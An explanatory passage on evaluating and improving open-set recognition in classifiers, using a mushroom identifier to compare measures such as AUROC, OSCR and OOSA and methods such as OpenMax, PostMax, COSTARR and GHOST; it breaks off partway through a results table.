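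Published work has mostly examined inputs from known classes. In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) trained networks on handwritten digits and gave them the letters *a* to *m* as examples to reject. Several of those letters resemble digits, such as *i* and *l*, which look like a 1. Two of the training methods shrink the network's internal features for the examples to be rejected. Networks trained with these methods accepted and correctly named only 58.1% to 88.7% of the 1s, depending on the score, while the figure for digits other than 1 and 9 was above 96.7%. An average over all ten digits would have hidden most of the drop for 1s. The comparison uses the same threshold for every class, as Rabinowitz and colleagues did in their per-class results for GHOST, and it doesn't break down the false positives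 by the class they were assigned.

### Why low rates need a logarithmic axis

A system that handles many unknown inputs may need a false-positive rate of 1% or 0.1%. On a linear axis ten centimetres wide, everything below 1% occupies the first millimetre. A logarithmic axis gives equal width to each tenfold change, so the range from 0.1% to 1% takes as much room as the range from 10% to 100%. Bisgin and colleagues draw their OSCR curves this way because most applications need few false positives. A logarithmic axis also keeps the shape of a per-class curve the same for both rates, because dividing *a*ₖ by a constant to get *b*ₖ only shifts the curve sideways.

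A logarithmic axis has no zero, so the curve must start at the lowest nonzero rate the test can measure. With 1,000 unknown mushrooms, that rate is 0.1%, or one photograph. One photograph is weak evidence for a low rate, as the later discussion of test size explains. The death cap's rate (b) has only 100 unknown mushrooms in its denominator, so its lowest nonzero value is 1%.

Some curves stop well before that limit. A softmax probability can be so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1. If 2% of unknown inputs have this top score, no threshold can separate them from each other, and the false-positive rate jumps from zero to 2%. This happened in Bisgin and colleagues' experiments with an ordinary network scored by its maximum softmax probability. On their hardest test, the network had an AUROC of 0.80, but every threshold that accepted any inputs gave a false-positive rate above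 1%.

Bisgin and colleagues conclude that the area under the OSCR curve is not a valid basis for comparison, since the curves cover different ranges of the axis. That seems too strong as an objection to the area itself, because a gap below a false-positive rate of 2% can change it by at most 0.02. The bigger problem is that low rates contribute so little to an area computed on a linear axis that a method that fails completely at those rates can still score higher than one that doesn't.

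Their own single-number summary avoids this by adding up the correct classification rates at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%, counting zero for any rate the curve doesn't reach. The highest possible total is 4, and each tenfold step carries the same weight.

### The dispute over AUROC

AUROC is the most familiar of these measures, and many papers on open-set recognition report it beside closed-set accuracy. Bisgin and colleagues "vigorously discourage" this use. They argue that AUROC evaluates only out-of-distribution detection in the narrow sense, and that closed-set accuracy describes only the end of the OSCR curve where the classifier accepts every input. Neither number shows how many known inputs the system would still classify correctly at a useful threshold.

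They tested the point on a large scale. They divided classes from ImageNet into three groups: known classes, "negative" classes that serve as training examples of things to reject, and unknown classes that appear only in the final test. They did this in three ways, to vary the difficulty:

- In the easiest division for rejection, the known classes were dogs, the negatives were other four-legged animals, and the unknown inputs were things like vehicles, devices and food.
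- In the middle one, dogs supplied both the known and the negative classes, and the unknown inputs were other four-legged animals.
- In the hardest, all three groups came from the same broad categories.

For each division, they trained the same type of network in three ways. The first used only the known classes, the second added a "garbage" class for the negatives, and the third trained the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes whenever it saw a negative. They scored each network in five ways, which made 15 combinations per division.

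For both negative and unknown test images, the highest AUROC in every division went to the maximum logit. On that evidence a reader would conclude, as Bisgin and colleagues say Vaze and colleagues did, that no dedicated open-set method outperforms this simple score. The correct classification rates don't support the conclusion. These are four of the results for dogs against vehicles, devices and food, where OpenMax is a method that lowers the scores of inputs whose features lie far from a class's average:

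| Score | Training | AUROC | CCR at 0.1% FPR | CCR at 1% FPR | CCR at 10% FPR | Closed-set accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | Even probabilities | 0.979 | 21.1% | 49.6% | 67.3% | 68.4% |
| OpenMax | Even probabilities | 0.954 | 36.2% | 58.6% | 67.2% | 68.9% |
| Maximum logit | Garbage class | 0.968 | 2.3% | 48.0% | 64.6% | 66.6% |
| OpenMax | Garbage class | 0.915 | 31.1% | 55.5% | 61.3% | 64.5% |

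With the garbage class, the maximum logit's AUROC is 0.05 higher than OpenMax's. But a system limited to one false positive per thousand unknown images would name 2.3% of the dogs correctly with the maximum logit and 31.1% with OpenMax. At a limit of one in ten, the maximum logit does better again. AUROC doesn't show which method is better at the false-positive rate an application can tolerate.

Names contribute less to the reversal than the argument against AUROC suggests. In the first two rows, the closed-set accuracies differ by half a percentage point, and the two OSCR curves stay within 2 points of each other above a 10% false-positive rate. They are further apart only at low rates, which cover a small part of the ordinary axis. The area under the OSCR curve would therefore be nearly equal for the two methods, even though it takes names into account. The sum of correct classification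 rates that Bisgin and colleagues prefer does distinguish them, with 2.31 for OpenMax and 2.06 for the maximum logit. On the hardest division, the choice of measure matters less because all the methods perform similarly.

Two years later, all four of them joined van den Bergh in a paper that takes a milder position. Van den Bergh and colleagues again report AUROC, which measures how well the score separates known from unknown inputs, and closed-set accuracy, which measures how often known inputs get the right name, because both are easier to interpret than the combined measures. They draw their main conclusions from OOSA and the area under the OSCR curve, which the earlier study had declined to compute. Their results also give another example of AUROC's limits, since the training methods that harmed particular known classes still separated known from unknown inputs well. AUROC is reasonable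 for diagnosing a system's performance but gives little help in deciding whether the system is good enough for a task with a strict limit on false names.

### F-scores and the OpenAUC alternative

Another family of measures starts from ordinary classification. The open-set F-score combines precision, the share of accepted names that are right, with recall, the share of known inputs that get their right name:

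$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The F-score responds to false positives, since an unknown mushroom accepted as a chanterelle lowers precision. When testers average precision class by class, the F-score also depends on which name the mushroom got, unlike the five numbers above. But it counts a known mushroom given the wrong name as the same kind of error. *OpenAUC* (2022) proves that this makes the F-score inconsistent with the goal of open-set recognition, because for a classifier with enough false positives, there is another with the same F-score that rejects no unknown inputs.

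A test with 1,000 known and 100 unknown mushrooms shows how that can happen:

| | Identifier 1 | Identifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Known, accepted under the right name | 900 | 900 |
| Known, accepted under a wrong name | 60 | 0 |
| Known, rejected | 40 | 100 |
| Unknown, accepted | 40 | 100 |
| Unknown, rejected | 60 | 0 |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Overall false-positive rate | 40% | 100% |

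Identifier 2 rejects the 60 known mushrooms that identifier 1 misnames, and gives those wrong names to 60 unknown mushrooms instead. Each species therefore has the same number of false positives with either identifier. It also has the same number of missed specimens, because a death cap counts as missed whether it is misnamed or rejected. Both identifiers have an F-score of 0.9.

Youden's index has the same defect. It is the true-positive rate plus the true-negative rate, minus one, and for a known species a true negative is any other mushroom that didn't get its name. The exchange leaves all the other counts for each species unchanged, so the number of true negatives and the index stay the same too. The example shows that a high F-score or Youden's index is no evidence that a classifier rejects unknown inputs, although an identifier that rejects exactly the known mushrooms it would misname,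 and no unknown ones, would be an odd design.

*OpenAUC* also objects to adding or multiplying AUROC and closed-set accuracy. In the ten-photograph example, closed-set accuracy is 80% with either score, so any sum or product ranks score A first because of its higher AUROC, although the classifier names more mushrooms correctly with score B at the same false-positive rate. Closed-set accuracy counts a correct name even when the threshold rejects the photograph, and AUROC gives credit for a high score even when the name is wrong.

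The paper's alternative requires both successes on the same input. OpenAUC is the chance that, for a random pair, the classifier names the known input correctly and also scores it above the unknown one:

$$\text{OpenAUC} = P\big(\hat{k}(x_K) = y(x_K)\ \text{and}\ s(x_K) > s(x_U)\big)$$

Among the 25 pairs, 18 meet both conditions under score A and 20 under score B. The resulting values, 0.72 and 0.80, equal the areas under the OSCR curves, and the two measures always agree for a classifier that follows the threshold rule. The advantages of the pairwise form are mainly practical. It needs no numerical integration, and the paper uses it to build a training objective that raises OpenAUC directly. It has the same weakness as the area at low false-positive rates, and it is no better suited to per-class claims because it uses only the score of each unknown input.

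### A threshold set on stand-in unknowns

*OpenAUC* requires a good measure to be insensitive to the threshold, because the best threshold depends on how many inputs will be unknown, and developers don't know that during training. Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, reject this requirement because an engineer installing a classifier needs a threshold, and an area under a curve doesn't supply one. Reading a threshold off the OSCR curve doesn't solve this, because the curve is computed from the unknown inputs in the test, which the engineer of a real system wouldn't have seen.

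OOSA fixes the threshold before testing, as happens in practice. The developer collects validation images of the known classes and a surrogate set, images of other things that stand in for the unknown inputs, then picks the threshold that gives the highest open-set accuracy on them. The tester applies that threshold, unchanged, to new images of the known classes and to unknown inputs of other kinds. The result therefore includes any accuracy lost because the surrogate set differs from the unknown inputs. With score B and the ten photographs, the best threshold gives an open-set accuracy of 0.90. A developer whose surrogate set showed boots and dead leaves might have chosen 0.6, which accepts two of the five unknown mushrooms and lowers the accuracy to 0.70.

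That loss can change a ranking. Cruz and colleagues compared their own score, PostMax, which divides the highest logit by the overall size of the network's features, with the maximum softmax probability. The known classes were the thousand of ImageNet. In one experiment they set the thresholds on stand-ins that were easy to tell from the known classes, and tested on unknown classes that closely resembled them. For one of their two networks the results were:

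| Measure | PostMax | Maximum softmax |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| FPR95 | 68% | 73% |
| OOSA | 0.634 | 0.673 |

PostMax ranked the images better but had lower accuracy at the threshold it would have used in practice. The same happened with the other network. When Cruz and colleagues swapped the two sets, using hard stand-ins and easy unknown inputs, PostMax led on all three measures, with an OOSA of 0.818 against 0.740. They consider the hard set closer to a problem of telling similar classes apart than to typical open-set recognition. But a mushroom identifier would routinely encounter unknown species that closely resemble the known ones.

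Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SmoothOperator*, decline to use OOSA because it depends on surrogate images. They study how to recognize closely related classes, such as species of birds or models of aircraft. They argue that a threshold fitted to surrogate images, which often come from a different dataset, has no connection with the actual boundary between the known and unknown classes in the test. OOSA would then reflect the choice of surrogate more than the classifier's ability to tell a new species from a familiar one. They also object that OOSA needs an extra validation set. Instead they report AUROC, the area under the OSCR curve, and the correct classification rate at a 5% false-positive rate.

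The objection from Bahavan and colleagues is sound for their purpose, which is to compare ways of training a network. An OOSA figure reflects both the quality of the score and chance in where the threshold falls, and a different surrogate set could reverse the result, as the PostMax experiments show. But their own fixed-rate measure sets its threshold so that exactly 5% of the test's unknown inputs pass, which no developer can do for inputs that haven't arrived yet. They also used stand-ins for unknown inputs, tuning their method on images from other datasets.

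A measure used to support a claim about a deployed system should reflect the dependence on stand-ins, because the deployed threshold will depend on them too. An OOSA figure is informative only if the report names the surrogate and test sets, and it is more convincing if the tester repeats the exercise with several surrogate sets. A per-class version would need more, because stand-ins that mostly score highest as chanterelles can set a threshold for that class but give almost no guidance about which unknown mushrooms the identifier will call death caps.

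## Scores and training that keep unknown inputs from being named

No threshold can make up for a score that ranks inputs badly, so some methods compute a better score from an existing network. Others change the training so that the network responds weakly to unfamiliar inputs.

### Confidence far from the training data

Suppose a simpler identifier knows only the chanterelle and the death cap, and its network reduces each photograph to two features. The feature *x*₁ measures how yellow the cap is, with negative values for the death cap's pale green. The feature *x*₂ measures how slimy it looks, which doesn't help to tell these two species apart, so training has given it a weight of zero. The logits are *x*₁ for the chanterelle and −*x*₁ for the death cap, and softmax turns them into

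$$p_{\text{chanterelle}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x_1}}$$

The chanterelles in the training data lie around the point (2, 0) and the death caps around (−2, 0). Four new photographs give these results:

| Photograph | Features | Logits | Maximum softmax | Distance from the average chanterelle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical chanterelle | (2, 0) | 2, −2 | 0.982 | 0 |
| Yellow plastic bucket | (6, 0) | 6, −6 | 0.99999 | 4 |
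| Slimy yellow mushroom, unknown species | (2, 6) | 2, −2 | 0.982 | 6 |
| False chanterelle, an unknown look-alike | (2, 0.5) | 2, −2 | 0.982 | 0.5 |

The bucket gets the highest probability of the four because the gap between the logits grows with distance from the boundary, even in directions with no training examples. It also has the highest maximum logit. The slimy mushroom gets the same logits as a real chanterelle because its only unusual feature doesn't affect the last layer's output.

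Scheirer and colleagues used the term "open-space risk" for the risk of labelling inputs far from the known training examples. With a threshold of 0.95, the small identifier labels every point where *x*₁ exceeds 1.47 as "chanterelle". That region has no outer edge, and the training chanterelles fill only a small part of it. Bendale and Boult point out in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2016) that the definition doesn't specify how to measure distance or in what space to measure it.

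The remedy is a score that falls as the input moves away from the training examples of its best class. If μ is the average chanterelle, one such score is

$$s(x) = e^{-\lVert x - \mu \rVert}$$

With a threshold of 0.3, the identifier accepts only points within a distance of 1.2 from the average. It rejects the bucket and the slimy mushroom but accepts the false chanterelle, which scores 0.61. A score of this kind limits the size of the region in which the classifier gives a name. Unknown mushrooms that look like known ones still fall inside that region, and the score doesn't limit how many do.

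### OpenMax and the tail of the distances

OpenMax, the method that Bendale and Boult propose, applies the remedy to a trained network and gives it an explicit output for "unknown". It works in four steps:

1. For each class, the developer averages the logits of the training examples that the network classifies correctly. The average is a whole list of logits, one for each known class, because related classes tend to respond together: a photograph of a hammerhead also raises the logits of other sharks, whales and large fish.
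2. The developer measures how far each of those examples lies from its class average and fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances, 20 per class in the experiments. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, supplies the shape of this curve. The fitted curve *W*ₖ(*d*) turns a distance *d* into the probability that an input is an outlier for class *k*.
3. For a new input, OpenMax lowers the logits of the few highest-ranked classes in proportion to that probability and moves what it has taken away to a new logit for "unknown".
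4. Softmax then runs over the known classes and the unknown class together. The classifier rejects the input if "unknown" comes first or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

In symbols, with *r*ₖ as a weight that shrinks down the ranking, the third step is

$$\hat z_k = z_k\,\bigl(1 - r_k W_k(d_k)\bigr), \qquad \hat z_{\text{unknown}} = \sum_k (z_k - \hat z_k)$$

(The paper's printed algorithm has 1 − *W*ₖ where this formula has *W*ₖ. That would penalise inputs close to the average, so the version here follows the paper's description instead.)

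The three-species identifier gave an unknown species the logits 3, −4 and −5, which softmax converted to a probability of 0.999 for "chanterelle". Suppose these logits are far from the average chanterelle's, with an outlier probability of 0.9, and OpenMax revises only the top logit, at full weight. It lowers the chanterelle logit from 3 to 0.3 and assigns the 2.7 it removed to "unknown". Softmax then gives "unknown" 92% and "chanterelle" 8%.

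Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a network trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. They used 50,000 known images, 15,000 images from 360 other categories, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which look like nothing in particular but have been optimised by an algorithm to get a confident label. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than the best softmax threshold did. For one fooling image, it reduced the probability of "baseball" from softmax's 1.0 to 0.00. Fooling images are easier for OpenMax to detect because the optimisation raises one logit without reproducing the pattern of the related ones. A forager's camera doesn't produce such images, so the total probably overstates how well OpenMax would reject unfamiliar species.

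Bendale and Boult also report that OpenMax can fail when an unknown input, such as an unfamiliar shark, produces nearly the same logits as a known one. They keep the ordinary probability threshold partly for such cases. They prove that OpenMax limits open-space risk, but only when distance is measured between lists of logits. The slimy mushroom has the same logits as a typical chanterelle, so the measured distance between them is zero.

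Later versions measure distance between features instead, but they can miss a different kind of outlier. Van den Bergh and colleagues use the cosine distance, which compares the directions of two lists of features and ignores their lengths. The bucket at (6, 0) lies in exactly the same direction as the average chanterelle, so this version can't identify it as an outlier. They tested OpenMax on the same three divisions of ImageNet that Bisgin and colleagues used. It raised operational open-set accuracy (OOSA) from 83.7% to 86.2% on the easiest division. On the hardest, where known and unknown classes come from the same broad categories, it scored 78.0%, compared with 78.2% for plain softmax.

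### Training on things to reject

A developer can also photograph boots, dead leaves and a few unwanted species, and train the network to reject them. These background examples let the network learn features that it could not learn from the distances between known classes.

An early method described by Dhamija and colleagues needs only a constant α in the denominator of softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{\alpha} + \sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

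With α = 6, the unknown species with logits 3, −4 and −5 scores 0.05 instead of 0.999, while a clear chanterelle with logits 9, 2 and 1 still scores 0.95. The constant α acts as a fixed logit for "none of the above". A network with an extra class instead computes that logit for each input, after training on background examples labelled as that class.

Training with a background class works if the background examples represent the unknown inputs that will arrive. Dhamija and colleagues note that many academic datasets are built to meet this condition, but the real world contains a nearly infinite variety of things to reject. An extra class also forces all unwanted inputs into one region of the feature space, even if they differ widely or closely resemble a known class. Dhamija and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, with Latin letters as the background class, and then showed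 it Devanagari characters. Most fell in the background region, but many overlapped with the digits, and some of those got high probabilities.

Their alternative, the entropic open-set loss, adds no class. A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. For a known example of class *k* the loss is the usual −log *p*ₖ, but for a background example it averages over all *C* known classes:

$$J(x) = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C} \log p_k$$

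With three species, a boot that gets probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a loss of 3.08. The loss is lowest, at 1.10, when each species gets one third. Training therefore pushes background examples towards even probabilities, and any threshold above one third then rejects them.

A network can most easily produce even probabilities by making all its features small. If the last layer only multiplies features by weights, without adding constants, features of zero give every class a logit of zero. Dhamija and colleagues prove that this point minimises the loss, but other points may too, such as (0, 6) in the two-feature example, which also gives two equal logits. Their Objectosphere loss removes this ambiguity by penalising background examples for any feature length above zero, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared features. It also penalises known examples whose feature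 length is below a set minimum.

Training that pushes background features towards zero also shrinks the features of a known class that resembles the background, and members of that class lose the features that identified them. Van den Bergh and colleagues call this magnitude collapse. It happened to the digit 1 in the experiment described earlier. On the hardest ImageNet division, differences in average feature length between known classes explained up to 38% of the variation in how often they were classified correctly. If the developer of the mushroom identifier adds many photographs of deadly look-alikes as background, the network could stop recognising the species they resemble.

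Van den Bergh and colleagues recommend the extra class because it avoids this pressure. The network has to be confident about background examples too, which requires long features. In the two-feature example, a probability of 0.99 requires *x*₁ to be at least 2.3. But the protection is incomplete. In their supplementary results, a network with an extra class accepted 67.0% to 94.8% of 1s under the right name, depending on the score, compared with 94.1% to 97.6% for a network trained on digits alone.

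### PostMax and the length of the features

PostMax, which Cruz and colleagues propose, needs no background examples. It divides the best logit by the length of the features:

$$s(x) = \frac{\max_k z_k}{\lVert F(x) \rVert}$$

A typical chanterelle at (2, 0) scores 1. The slimy mushroom has the same logit but a feature length of 6.3, so it scores 0.32. PostMax then fits a generalised Pareto distribution, another curve from extreme-value theory, to the scores of correctly classified training examples and uses it to convert each new score into a probability. All classes share one curve, so this step makes the numbers easier to read but doesn't change the ranking of the inputs.

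The division helps only if unknown inputs have longer features than known ones. Cruz and colleagues found that they do in large networks trained on ImageNet. For one class, 20 real examples had an average feature length of 3.48, while images from five unknown collections that the network mistook for that class had averages between 5.26 and 5.92. These images had large feature values where the real examples had small ones. Dhamija and colleagues had found the opposite in small networks trained on digits, where the division makes matters worse by raising the scores of inputs with unusually short features. The division also fails to reject the bucket, because its logit of 6 and feature length of 6 give it the same score as a typical chanterelle.

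PostMax's advantage also depends on the source of the unknown inputs. With Hiera-H, a large image classifier, PostMax had an OOSA of 0.864, compared with 0.814 for plain softmax, when the unknown inputs came from a broad collection of web photographs. On NINCO, a collection carefully built to exclude every ImageNet class, PostMax scored 0.740 and softmax scored 0.739.

### Training and score together

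Developers can combine either kind of training with any of these scores, and the choices affect each other. Van den Bergh and colleagues treat open-set recognition as two stages, training followed by scoring, and tested every pairing of five training methods with five scores. They trained each network from scratch, so that no earlier exposure to the unknown classes could leak in. These are some of the results for the hardest ImageNet division:

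| Training | Score | Area under the OSCR curve | OOSA | CCR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | Maximum softmax | 78.1% | 78.2% | 21.4% |
| Known classes only | PostMax | 78.9% | 79.1% | 17.7% |
| Extra class | Maximum softmax | 77.8% | 70.7% | 24.5% |
| Extra class | PostMax | 79.7% | 79.4% | 23.5% |
| Objectosphere | Maximum softmax | 78.1% | 75.2% | 26.6% |
| Objectosphere | PostMax | 76.9% | 71.4% | 11.4% |

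PostMax raises OOSA by 8.7 points for the network with an extra class but lowers it by 3.8 points for the Objectosphere network. The drop is consistent with the magnitude-collapse explanation, because PostMax relies on feature lengths that the Objectosphere loss has distorted.

Van den Bergh and colleagues present the extra class with PostMax as a way to reach state-of-the-art results, citing a gain of 8.3 points. That gain is over the same network with plain softmax, which does unusually badly on OOSA, probably because its threshold suits the familiar background and lets new kinds of unknown input through. Compared with ordinary training and plain softmax, the gain is 1.2 points. On the middle division, the best OOSA came from a method trained without background examples and scored with GHOST, which compares each input with a statistical model of its highest-scoring class.

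The last column matters more when false names must be strictly limited. No combination in the study correctly named more than 26.6% of the known images on this division while holding the overall false-positive rate to 1%. For a network trained only on known classes, PostMax raised OOSA but lowered the share of known images correctly named at that 1% rate.

Results were much better in small tests. With four known classes of small photographs and 50 unknown ones, an extra class raised OOSA under plain softmax from 84.4% to 93.6%. The known classes had little in common with the background, which made training easy.

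### COSTARR and the features that the last layer ignores

The small identifier wrongly named the slimy mushroom because training had set the weight for sliminess to zero. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that this happens throughout large networks. To tell the known classes apart, a network must give each class small weights for most of the features that identify other classes, but these small weights also discard evidence that an input belongs to no known class. Based on this "attenuation hypothesis", their score uses the features both before and after the weights are applied.

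For the slimy mushroom, the features before the last layer are (2, 6). Multiplying each one by the chanterelle's weight for it, 1 and 0, gives (2, 0). COSTARR joins the two lists into (2, 6, 2, 0) and compares the result with the average list for correctly classified chanterelles, here (2, 0, 2, 0). With *C*ₖ for the joined list, μₖ for the class average and λ for the best logit rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the score is

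$$s(x) = \lambda(x)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl(1 + \cos\bigl(C_{\hat k}(x), \mu_{\hat k}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The factor after λ is 1 for a typical chanterelle, 0.71 for the slimy mushroom and 0.99 for the false chanterelle. If the training logits ran from 0 to 4, the full scores are 0.50, 0.36 and 0.50. The bucket gets 1.00, the highest possible score, because the cosine ignores length and λ increases with the logit. COSTARR therefore doesn't meet the condition that a score fall with distance in every direction, and the evidence for it is experimental.

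COSTARR is more likely to reject a photograph that the network has misclassified, which would help a forager. If the network mistakes a death cap for a fly agaric, COSTARR compares the photograph with the average fly agaric, which lowers the score. Rabinowitz and colleagues list this as a limitation but add that it may be an advantage in practice.

Their test used five networks that others had already trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. They set each threshold on 10,000 newer photographs of the known classes and 10,000 stand-ins for the unknown ones, and then applied it to five sets of 10,000 other known images and four collections of unknown ones. These are the OOSA figures for NINCO:

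| Network | Maximum logit | Maximum softmax | PostMax | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.641 | 0.675 | 0.623 | 0.693 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.692 | 0.707 | 0.714 | 0.744 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.732 | 0.734 | 0.755 | 0.756 |
| ViT-H | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.749 | 0.780 |
| Hiera-H | 0.723 | 0.744 | 0.758 | 0.788 |

COSTARR came first for every network and every collection in this test, which is the best evidence for it. The published p-values add little evidence. Some are below 10⁻¹⁴, but the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which the paper names, can't produce a value below about 0.00006 from 15 runs.

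Rabinowitz and colleagues chose new stand-ins because the sets that Cruz and colleagues used overlap with ImageNet's classes by more than 40%. One of those sets also supplied the unknown inputs in the experiment where plain softmax beat PostMax, so some of PostMax's apparent errors there may have been correct names for known objects.

The evidence for the hypothesis is weaker than the evidence for the score. On NINCO with Hiera-H, the area under the OSCR curve was 0.812 for COSTARR, 0.809 for a version with only the features before the last layer, and 0.807 for a version with only the weighted features after it. Plain softmax reached 0.760. Most of the gain seems to come from comparing the input with the average of a class, whichever features the comparison uses. With ResNet-50, the version with only the weighted features fell to 0.365, but these cut-down versions also chose the class differently,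 so the cause isn't clear.

Yang, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2026) tried COSTARR on text in *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP*. They trained two small language models, BERT and GPT-2, to assign abstracts of scientific papers to 132 subject areas and held back 44 others as unknown. With BERT, the OOSA was 0.319 for both COSTARR and the maximum logit, and 0.320 for softmax. Since every score did badly, the classifiers were probably the cause. BERT had reached 0.752 in a preliminary trial with only eight subject areas.

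### Whether a better classifier is enough

Results like these bear on Vaze and colleagues' claim, as summarised by Cruz and colleagues, that ordinary closed-set classifiers are sufficient. On this view, a developer should make the classifier as accurate as possible on its known classes and put a simple threshold on the logits. If this is right, most of the methods above are unnecessary.

The COSTARR experiments allow a rough comparison of the two strategies, because they cover weak and strong networks with the same unknown images. On NINCO, ResNet-50 with the maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 0.77. Replacing the network with Hiera-H raises it to 0.84, and replacing the score with COSTARR as well raises it to 0.91. The better network and the better score contribute about equally. If the starting point is the maximum logit, the network takes the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.79 and the score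 takes it from there to 0.91. (The two networks differ in size and design as well as accuracy, so the comparison says only roughly what accuracy is worth.)

A good classifier therefore helps a great deal in keeping unknown inputs from being named, but these tests don't show that it is enough. The attenuation hypothesis may explain why. Training for accuracy on known classes rewards a network for ignoring features that don't separate those classes, which can include the features that mark an input as unknown. Bisgin and colleagues' results at low false-positive rates are consistent with this.

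OpenMax and COSTARR compare an input with the class it would be assigned. They can therefore reject unknown mushrooms that would be named chanterelles more often than those that would be named death caps, even with one threshold for both classes. But the published comparisons don't break down false positives by assigned class, so there is little evidence on per-class error rates for any of these methods.

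### Softer answers than rejection

Rejecting a photograph discards the information the classifier has about it. Bendale and Boult suggest that a system could send a rejected input to a person for labelling, use another kind of sensor, or clean up the image and try again. OpenMax can also list the five most probable classes instead of naming one.

In the first comparison of scores, softmax gave the blurred death cap a score of 0.55 for fly agaric and 0.45 for death cap. A set of possible classes works well here, because "fly agaric or death cap" is correct and is enough to keep a forager from eating the mushroom. Conformal prediction builds such sets with a statistical guarantee that holds under certain conditions, discussed in a later section.

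The classifier can also back off to a broader category. Fly agarics and death caps both belong to the genus *Amanita*, and the simplest rule adds up the probabilities of the known species in a genus:

$$p_{\text{Amanita}} = p_{\text{fly agaric}} + p_{\text{death cap}} = 0.55 + 0.45 \approx 1$$

The identifier can then answer "some kind of *Amanita*". It could also correctly give that answer for an *Amanita* species it has never seen, if the photograph raises the logits of the known *Amanita* species, as an unknown shark raises the logits of the known sharks.

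The broader name needs its own false-positive rate. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 unknown mushrooms in the test are other species of *Amanita*, and that the identifier names only the genus for 150 photographs it would otherwise have rejected. If 120 of those answers are correct, the other 30 are false positives for the genus. Since 800 of the unknown mushrooms don't belong to the genus, its false-positive rate is 30/800, or 3.75%. Counting all 150 answers as errors would penalise the identifier for the 120 it got right.

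Adding species probabilities to score a genus doesn't help prevent false chanterelle identifications, which are the most harmful errors. The identifier has only one *Cantharellus* species among its classes, so the genus and the species get the same probability, and an unknown mushroom with a softmax score of 0.999 for "chanterelle" never triggers the back-off to the genus name. A distance score could trigger it if the identifier accepted the genus name at a greater distance from the average chanterelle than the species name. To choose that greater distance, the developer would need photographs of other *Cantharellus* species and of the poisonous mushrooms that resemble them.

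## One threshold for all classes or one for each

In the examples so far, one threshold applied to every class. Developers often set it by choosing a share of known inputs that the classifier must keep, usually 95%, and that share is an average over the classes. Suppose a developer has a new version of the three-species identifier and sets its threshold on 9,000 calibration photographs, all with the right best class:

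| Species | Calibration photographs | Accepted | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanterelle | 8,000 | 7,760 | 3% |
| Fly agaric | 900 | 720 | 20% |
| Death cap | 100 | 70 | 30% |
| All | 9,000 | 8,550 | 5% |

The overall rate is what the developer intended, but the identifier rejects real death caps ten times as often as real chanterelles. This difference isn't visible in the overall rate because most of the photographs show chanterelles.

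This happens because the three species' scores have different distributions. Training rewards a network for making the correct class's logit higher than the others, but it doesn't require the winning logit to be equally high for every class. Guarrera and colleagues plotted the winning logits of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and found that the distributions differed between classes. Softmax probabilities also vary by class, and tend to be lower for a species that closely resembles another known class.

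A developer can either change the score so that it means the same thing for every class or keep the score and give each class its own threshold.

### A score in units of each class's own spread

GHOST, short for Gaussian Hypothesis Open-Set Technique, changes the score. For each class, the developer takes the training examples that the network classifies correctly and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every feature. For a new input, GHOST adds up how many standard deviations each feature lies from the mean of the best class, then divides the best logit by that sum:

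$$d(x) = \sum_i \frac{|F_i(x) - \mu_{\hat k,i}|}{\sigma_{\hat k,i}}, \qquad s(x) = \frac{z_{\hat k}}{d(x)}$$

The standard deviations adjust the score to the class. In the two-feature identifier, suppose that chanterelles vary little, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both features, while death caps vary much more in how slimy they look, with a standard deviation of 2 in that feature:

| Photograph | Features | Best logit | Distance from class average | Deviation *d* | GHOST score |
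|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slimy death cap | (−2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Slimy yellow mushroom, unknown species | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Yellow plastic bucket | (6, 0) | 6 | 4 | 8 | 0.75 |

The first two photographs have the same logit and lie at the same distance from their class averages, so neither number can separate them. GHOST can, because this much slime is normal for a death cap but very unusual for a chanterelle. A threshold of 1 accepts only the death cap. The bucket shows a limit of the method. As an object gets yellower, its logit and its deviation grow together, so its score falls towards 0.5 but never below it. A threshold under 0.5 would therefore accept yellow objects no matter how far they are from the class average.

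Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that GHOST, unlike OpenMax, has no settings to tune. It also uses all the correctly classified examples of a class, where OpenMax uses only the few most distant, so a single mislabelled photograph has little influence.

The coefficient of variation measures how unequally a method treats the classes. It is the standard deviation of the classes' correct classification rates *r*ₖ divided by their mean, with the threshold set to give a certain overall false-positive rate. It is zero when all the rates are equal. In the earlier example, the rates for the three species were 90%, 85% and 60% at an overall false-positive rate of 3%. Their mean is 78% and their standard deviation is 16 points, so the coefficient is 0.21.

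These are the coefficients at an overall false-positive rate of 10%, for a large network (MAE-H) trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. OpenImage-O is a broad collection of public photographs, the easy and hard sets come from a larger version of ImageNet, and NNGuide is a score that also uses the input's similarity to a sample of training images:

| Unknown inputs | GHOST | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | NNGuide |
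|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 1.16 |
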